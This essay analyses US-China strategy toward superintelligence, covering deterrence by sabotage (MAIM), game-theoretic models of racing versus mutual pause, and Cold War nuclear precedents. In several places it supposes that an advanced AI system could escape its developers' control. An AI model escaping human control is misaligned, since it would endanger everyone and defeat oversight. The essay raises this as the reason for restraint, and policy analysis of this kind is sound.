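A government that waits for full autonomy before acting could act too late. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Nobody has observed one, so a government would have to set its threshold without knowing how much time it had. An earlier threshold would be safer, but it would also apply to ordinary products because, as Abecassis points out, a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too.

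Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive is sufficient. But a state knows when it is attacking another country's power grid, whereas it could cross a rival's undeclared line on AI without realizing it, because companies release better models all the time for ordinary commercial reasons.

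The saboteur also has to know what its rival is doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because the threat depends on states being able to tell when a rival has crossed a line, and they might not be able to do that without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and add inspections later, which avoids the circularity only if the espionage is good enough from the start.

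### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that an attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAD relies on punishment, because retaliation cannot stop missiles that have already landed. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and only its most extreme steps, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, are punishment.

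This difference answers some of the objections. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that victims of an AI-enabled attack could identify the attacker or still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM requires neither, because states would disrupt a dangerous project before anyone used the AI against them. But denial is harder in another way, because the sabotage has to work and rivals must be able to repeat it whenever the project recovers.

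Experience with nuclear programmes gives reasons to doubt this strategy. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger secret effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI developers can also restore a copy of a model saved before the sabotage. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

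Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more exposed to sabotage. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. They also depend on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all this would take money and effort away from research. Delaney adds that just claiming to have tampered with a model might help a saboteur, if the owner then stopped trusting it for military use. Mazarr, however, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

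Whether a delay is enough to deter a government depends on how much it expects to gain. Suppose it values winning at 100 units, expects to lose 10 if rivals wreck its project, and gets nothing for holding back. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the expected value of going ahead is 100(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, which is negative only when *s* exceeds about 91 per cent. If rivals also threatened targets unrelated to AI and raised the loss from failure to 100, any chance above 50 per cent would be enough. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage alone would probably not deter a highly motivated state, so MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

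Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state may have little reason to give in to the threat, since it would lose its project whether it gave in or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and encourage the state to pursue safer ones. The state would then have something to lose by defying the threat, but only if it could tell which work would not be attacked. They add that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended.

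An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that deterrence collapses when the winner takes everything. Each side hurries to launch first because it fears defeat more than it fears an unsafe system. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize. The article calls this the "suicide region", where mutual destruction is a background condition that no longer deters anyone.

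The Lowy argument is strongest if each government expects its rival to race regardless. Holding back would then give up the prize without removing the danger. If a government believes its restraint would lead its rival to slow down too, ignoring a high risk of extinction is no longer the obvious choice. Hendrycks and his co-authors also assume the prize is enormous, but they expect the state that is behind to sabotage the leader. A frightened government might well try sabotage while speeding up its own work. Delaney thinks this combination would probably lead to escalation, but that a state worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to limit its own AI if its rival slowed down in exchange.

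### Threatening a nuclear power

A state may be unwilling to attack the AI projects of a country that could destroy it. The best-known preventive strikes on nuclear programmes, against Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, all hit countries without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

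China would take a much greater risk by attacking American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. Washington could try to encourage that preference by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear lines and agreed steps of escalation. It would also preserve the chance of an American victory.

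Supporters of MAIM expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But this was not an attack by one nuclear power on another's territory in peacetime, so it is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would launch one.

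Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to set American AI back by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These inputs are personal judgements, and two are hard to separate because China's willingness to attack depends on how it expects the United States to react. Even so, the estimate casts doubt on the claim that MAIM already describes the situation states are in.

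Mazarr likewise says that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest with no imminent moment of defeat. The understandings Trump and Xi reached in 2026 covered talks on AI risk, a channel for incidents and the human role in military decisions. None of them specifies what kind of AI project would provoke an attack, and a threat cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

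### The risk of preventive attack

Strategists usually distinguish a preemptive attack, which responds to an attack that seems imminent, from a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Most MAIM attacks would be preventive. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might push states towards such an attack, either to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper's answer to whether this could happen as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter also describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how much AI could change may make war more likely, but saying nothing would leave leaders unprepared.

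Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want to make China more worried about superintelligence, because China will not threaten sabotage over something it does not fear. But the same fear could lead China to attack too early or go too far. Mazarr quotes his earlier RAND critique, which warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" between governments that might misread each other. A state that reached superintelligence might also be able to block any attack, so its rivals would have a reason to strike before it got there.

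Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself. Even without a doctrine, a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose war once it lost hope of sabotaging or copying its rivals. They believe that open communication and a graduated response would make panic less likely. That is plausible for the early steps, where the damage is limited. But a public threat can also pressure the government that makes it to follow through, since failing to act could make later warnings less believable.

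An attack on Taiwan could hurt American AI without touching the American mainland. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Taiwan produces virtually all of the advanced chips needed to train and run leading AI models, and Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027. China had reasons to want the island long before the AI race, so Washington might struggle to tell whether an attack was aimed at AI. American export controls also give China less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stop.

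An attack on Taiwan, though, would be a slow way to halt a project that is nearly finished. It would cut off new chips, but those already in American data centres would keep working. It could also bring the United States into a war, and Delaney notes that attacks on data centres in America would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home to avoid depending on Taiwan. That would make Taiwan a less valuable target, but it would also remove one of the weak points that Hendrycks and Khoja say make sabotage feasible.

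Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is meant to make attacks pointless. It begins with American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI. The United States would follow China's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its own systems so that no single attack could cripple them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that nobody suddenly gains complete dominance, and his plan depends on this. If he is wrong, the same protections could protect a reckless project from the only outsiders able to stop it.

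Abecassis would instead draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Governments could see these more easily than progress inside a model, and they could act long before anyone was close to superintelligence. But people would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Abecassis recalls a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under that plan, states would use force to back up an agreement they had already made to stop.

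## The case for mutual restraint

An agreement to stop would work only if the United States and China both preferred mutual restraint to a race. Supporters of restraint think both countries have strong selfish reasons to prefer it. One of their main arguments starts from the beliefs of people who want to race.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to come quickly, since rivals could match gradual progress, and it would have to stop even a nuclear power from retaliating. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. If either assumption is false, the United States has much less reason to hurry. If both are true,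 the paper argues, a state has to get past three dangers to win the race.

One danger of a race is war, and Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a preventive attack by China. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide its project, but its construction sites, energy use and recruitment of scientists would probably give it away. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country had time for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the work, but that would give it more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

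Loss of control is another reason for restraint. A system that could defeat the armed forces of the great powers would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. It would also need to stay ahead of every other AI system, which suggests it would have to improve extremely fast. Researchers would then have very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

The last danger is concentrated power. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy could survive if the few people controlling such a system had the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the US Army as they had over foreign governments.

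Rendall and colleagues also list three risks, including war and loss of control, but their third is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. They think a race would make war more likely partly by encouraging states to automate military decisions, perhaps even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war.

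The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is a problem only for people who expect AI to bring a sudden and decisive advantage. Someone who wants the United States to lead in AI for ordinary economic reasons can reject that premise and much of the argument with it. Rendall and colleagues' warning about loss of control does not depend on that premise. But a supporter of racing could accept all these dangers and still reply that China will race whatever the United States does. Whether that reply works depends on what each country would do if it expected the other to hold back.

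### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. The numbers below are illustrative. Higher is better, and country A's result comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
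|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. Each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had paused. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

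Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Swapping the 3s and 4s is enough to produce one:

| Trust dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is now worse than pausing together, because even a country with no competitor might lose control of what it built. Each country does best by pausing if the other pauses, but still does best by racing if the other races. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both countries prefer the one in which they pause, but to reach it each must believe that the other will pause too.

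With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If a mutual pause were worth 10 instead of 4, a 13 per cent chance would be enough. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even very imperfect ways of checking compliance could suffice, because the benefits of avoiding a race are so large.

That conclusion also depends on what happens to a country that pauses alone. If A would get −10 in that case instead of 0, and a mutual pause were still worth 4, A would need to be about 92 per cent sure that B would pause too. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that states see being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes, so the required trust could be high. It would stay low only if racing did little to protect a country whose rival was also racing, perhaps because both would probably suffer the same disaster.

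A rational government could knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It goes ahead because 10 per cent is less than 20. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if American leaders cared only about their own country.

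A LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates how likely disaster must be before a race becomes a trust dilemma. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, *V* the value of winning and *D* the harm from disaster. If its rival pauses, a country can expect (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* from building alone and zero from pausing too, so it prefers to pause when *q* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *D*). That threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad.

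The formula omits the harm from losing the race because nobody loses if both countries pause. That harm still affects how sure each country must be that the other will keep its word. A reader of the essay also objects that leaders may not value the outcomes as their country would. A ruler who believed that superintelligence could save him from dying of old age might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse.

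### When pausing serves a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, offer a more detailed model of the same choice. Two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A pause is completely safe, while a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner (the state that is ahead) leads the laggard (the state that is behind).
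- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of disaster, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. If *C* is 5, disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much a lead matters. The higher it is, the closer the race is to a coin toss.

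A state gets 1 if it wins and keeps control. The loser gets 1 − *W* if the winner keeps control, and both get −*C* if the winner loses control. Racing while its rival pauses improves a state's odds of winning. If the two states are equal, the racer's chance rises from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent when *σ* is 0.1, or to about 68 per cent when *σ* is 0.2.

In the model, two states can face four situations. If a disaster would be harmful enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If it would do little enough harm, both race. In between, there may be a trust dilemma, in which each would pause if it expected the other to. If one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the frontrunner pauses and only the laggard races. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway, so it has little reason to take a risk, while the laggard's best chance is to skimp on safety.

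The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Both race if *C* is | Pausing needs trust if *C* is | Both pause if *C* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

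Pausing is easier when the prize is smaller, the race is less predictable, or the fear of disaster is greater. Roussel and colleagues consider fear of disaster the most important factor. If losing control seems twice as bad as winning seems good, racing is no longer the only stable outcome, even if the winner takes everything.

The results change if one state has a clear lead. This example keeps the other values in the first row of the table but assumes the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Both race if *C* is below about 1.4, and only the laggard races if it is between 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other. This gives some support to the idea that an American lead would make restraint easier, but only if China fears disaster enough. If it doesn't, China could take advantage of an American pause by continuing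 to race.

The model's assumption that a pause is completely safe favours pausing. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and never loses control of it. States would gain less from a pause that only reduced the danger. The LessWrong formula is less favourable to pausing because it assumes that nobody builds anything during a pause and that the prize is lost. Under that formula, at a 15 per cent risk, two countries can agree to stop only if disaster is more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

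The 15 per cent figure is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. At 5 per cent, with the other values as in the first row, both states would race unless *C* was at least 2.9, up from 1.6. But both would pause without trust once *C* reached 5.2, down from 8.9, because the model ties risk to speed, so a state that takes less risk also gains a smaller head start.

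Real governments can slow down without stopping, or change course when they see what a rival is doing. They also face elections and pressure from companies. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect a pause to be harder with more competitors. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Rendall and colleagues, so the two arguments are not independent.

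In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two equal countries that choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Both tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of acceleration. If the perceived risks outweigh the benefits, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still accelerate.

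Despite their contrasting titles, both papers find that cooperation becomes easier as the feared harm from a disaster rises relative to the prize. The main difference is that Abraham and colleagues assume one country will certainly build AGI, so the countries in their model can agree to proceed more carefully but not to stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Which game real leaders are playing depends on how much they fear losing control, and none of these models can show that.

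### From the Cuban crisis to the test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union came to fear a shared disaster in October 1962, when American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and considered an invasion. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), he put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

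Rendall and colleagues take the Cuban missile crisis as a warning that a government may risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But the crisis also made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to cooperate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

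An earlier attempt at restraint had failed. The three countries stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they had no treaty and no inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. That October, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested.

The negotiators originally wanted to ban all tests. But instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States insisted on inspecting suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year. Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, would accept no more than three. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty made inspections unnecessary, because each country could detect the other kinds of test from outside its rival's borders.

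The two superpowers also gave up little by signing the treaty. They could keep improving their weapons through underground tests, and Kennedy promised this to win support from the military and the Senate. Politicians had a further reason to sign because the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout, which moving the tests underground greatly reduced.

The arms race continued, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to join the treaty. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

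A moratorium on superintelligence would be much more ambitious than the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground nuclear tests. Like the proposed ban on all nuclear tests, it would stop the development that rivals care about most, and much of that work would happen inside computers, where other countries could not easily see it. A partial agreement covering only activities visible from outside might be easier. But it would offer less protection than the 1963 treaty did, because an AI system improved out of sight might escape its developers' control and threaten the whole world, which a single underground nuclear test did not.

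AI has also not yet had an incident that raised fears of losing control the way the Cuban missile crisis raised fears of nuclear war. The attack on Hugging Face did not bring two governments close to catastrophe. Waiting for an incident that serious to build support for restraint would be dangerous, because people might not be able to stop it.

### Who wants to hold back, and who refuses

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably. Roussel and colleagues report that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody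 should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but the result they cite is that 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity, which people can believe without wanting a ban.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. This is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a weaker objection to a mutual moratorium, under which Alibaba would have to stop too. Opponents of a mutual ban would need to show that China would refuse it or cheat, or that the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk even if nobody else is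 building it.

Some people inside the industry have asked for preparations rather than an immediate halt. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of frontier AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support for Amodei's call to slow down. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh also model two competing firms, and in their model restraint becomes easier as the danger rises.

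The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes its timetable, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their compute, let inspectors check it, and make their research transparent. Unlike an immediate moratorium, this plan would let people use very capable AI before development stops, but it would also bring both countries much closer to the danger.

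Gan thinks such a pause could become harder to sustain with time. Each country would keep acquiring chips, so one that cheated could catch up or pull ahead faster in the fifth year than in the first, leaving its rival less time to respond. In Gan's main example, the two countries have reason to keep cooperating for about 19 months, far short of Plan A's five years. Cheaper monitoring or joint commitments to safety research would extend this period. The figures are illustrative and depend on assumed costs and benefits, but changing them does not remove the problem. Rendall and colleagues add that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A moratorium might therefore allow years of safety research without providing a permanent solution.

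Governments have moved both toward and away from restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite two signs of growing official concern: the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the safety institutes that several governments then created. They also cite President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Rendall and colleagues record that in September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI.

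Beijing has not agreed to slow down either. The LessWrong essay notes that Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, though its author is unsure how to interpret this. Even if Xi and Trump both came to take that risk seriously, each would still need to know that the other did.

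## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

The strategies of winning, deterring and holding back are all based on comparing superintelligence to the bomb and China to the Soviet Union. Some critics reject both comparisons because they doubt that the United States and China are running the same race, and think AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make lessons from the Cold War unreliable.

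Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of AI, gave an early version of this view in *AI is not an arms race*, a 2023 essay for *Time*. A textbook arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country does better by arming. Grace thought AI might reward the opposite behaviour. She imagined a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint, and he trusts himself to do it more carefully than Bob would. Whether he should sprint depends on how easily the ice breaks and how bad it would be to arrive second, and calling the situation an arms race assumes the answers to both questions.

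### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the main case against the idea of a two-sided race in the chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

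A paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues traces how the idea of an AI race with China spread, and one of the four retells much of that history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for measures including looser copyright limits on training data.

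Chinese policy documents give little sign of a race to superintelligence. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's fullest statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, support the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted move to bring the country's compute under central control, which a serious state effort would require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the obsession with AGI as American. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, thinks Chinese developers compete more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

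The story Americans tell about a race could still be true. The Manhattan Project had no public narrative either, and a government that was secretly racing would have good reason to publish dull plans. But secrecy can leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Chinese laboratories, by contrast, still publish research and give away models. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chips.

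The contrary evidence has grown since 2025. In September of that year, Alibaba's Eddie Wu described his company's three-stage plan for reaching superintelligence, in which AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. The state-owned Bank of China had already announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support for the AI industry, and Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers' efforts to close the gap in self-improving AI. In November, the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain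 idea".

That same month the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article is evidence that people close to power take superintelligence seriously. However, jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down. His impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

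This is strong evidence against the claim that only American companies are in the race. Several Chinese companies aim to build AGI, and some are working on the kind of self-improvement that could lead beyond it. There is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government is sprinting towards superintelligence. A company's roadmap may be advertising, and a bank can finance AI because it expects factories and hospitals to use it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, disagrees with the sceptics and sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

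American companies would still be racing each other if China dropped out, and Congress could slow all of them with one law, whereas no legislature can bind both superpowers. If the race is mainly among companies, then Washington has more freedom to act alone than it usually claims. But Chinese companies could limit that freedom, even without seeking dominance, if they follow closely and would carry on when the Americans slowed down.

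### Two races that one side imagined

Americans have twice built nuclear weapons in response to a rival who was much further behind than they feared. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists had stayed in the country. Germany also controlled uranium mines and, from 1940, a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactor research. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that the research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. The physicists who continued never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

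The Allies did not learn this until November 1944. That month the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos intelligence mission, reached Strasbourg behind the advancing troops and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's colleagues. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer that the United States would not have to use its own bomb now, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

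By then the project had other purposes. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, remembered General Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat heard late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of spying and made him promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. In an essay forty years later, he recalled that some of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and that others hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan. Einstein said after the war that he would not have lifted a finger had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

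The imagined race with Germany then helped start a real one with the Soviet Union, which had run a small bomb programme since 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the programme under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, and gave it almost unlimited resources.

The missile gap followed the same pattern. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. US intelligence soon estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Air Force analysts, whose service would receive most of the new American missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Dwight Eisenhower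 doubted that it existed, but he would not reveal the secret reconnaissance flights behind his doubts.

In September 1961, with the help of the first spy satellites, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number may have been as low as four, while the United States had several dozen. Kennedy's government still expanded its missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. In 1967 Robert McNamara admitted that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. By then Moscow was building up its own arsenal in response.

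Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in the lobbying over AI, because companies with inside knowledge and a financial interest are describing the threat to officials who cannot easily check their claims. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people kept describing China as catching up or potentially winning. When she asked in Washington how large a lead would permit a slowdown, nobody had a clear answer.

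Governments can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that dismissed talk of a race with China because some earlier races were imaginary could make the same mistake.

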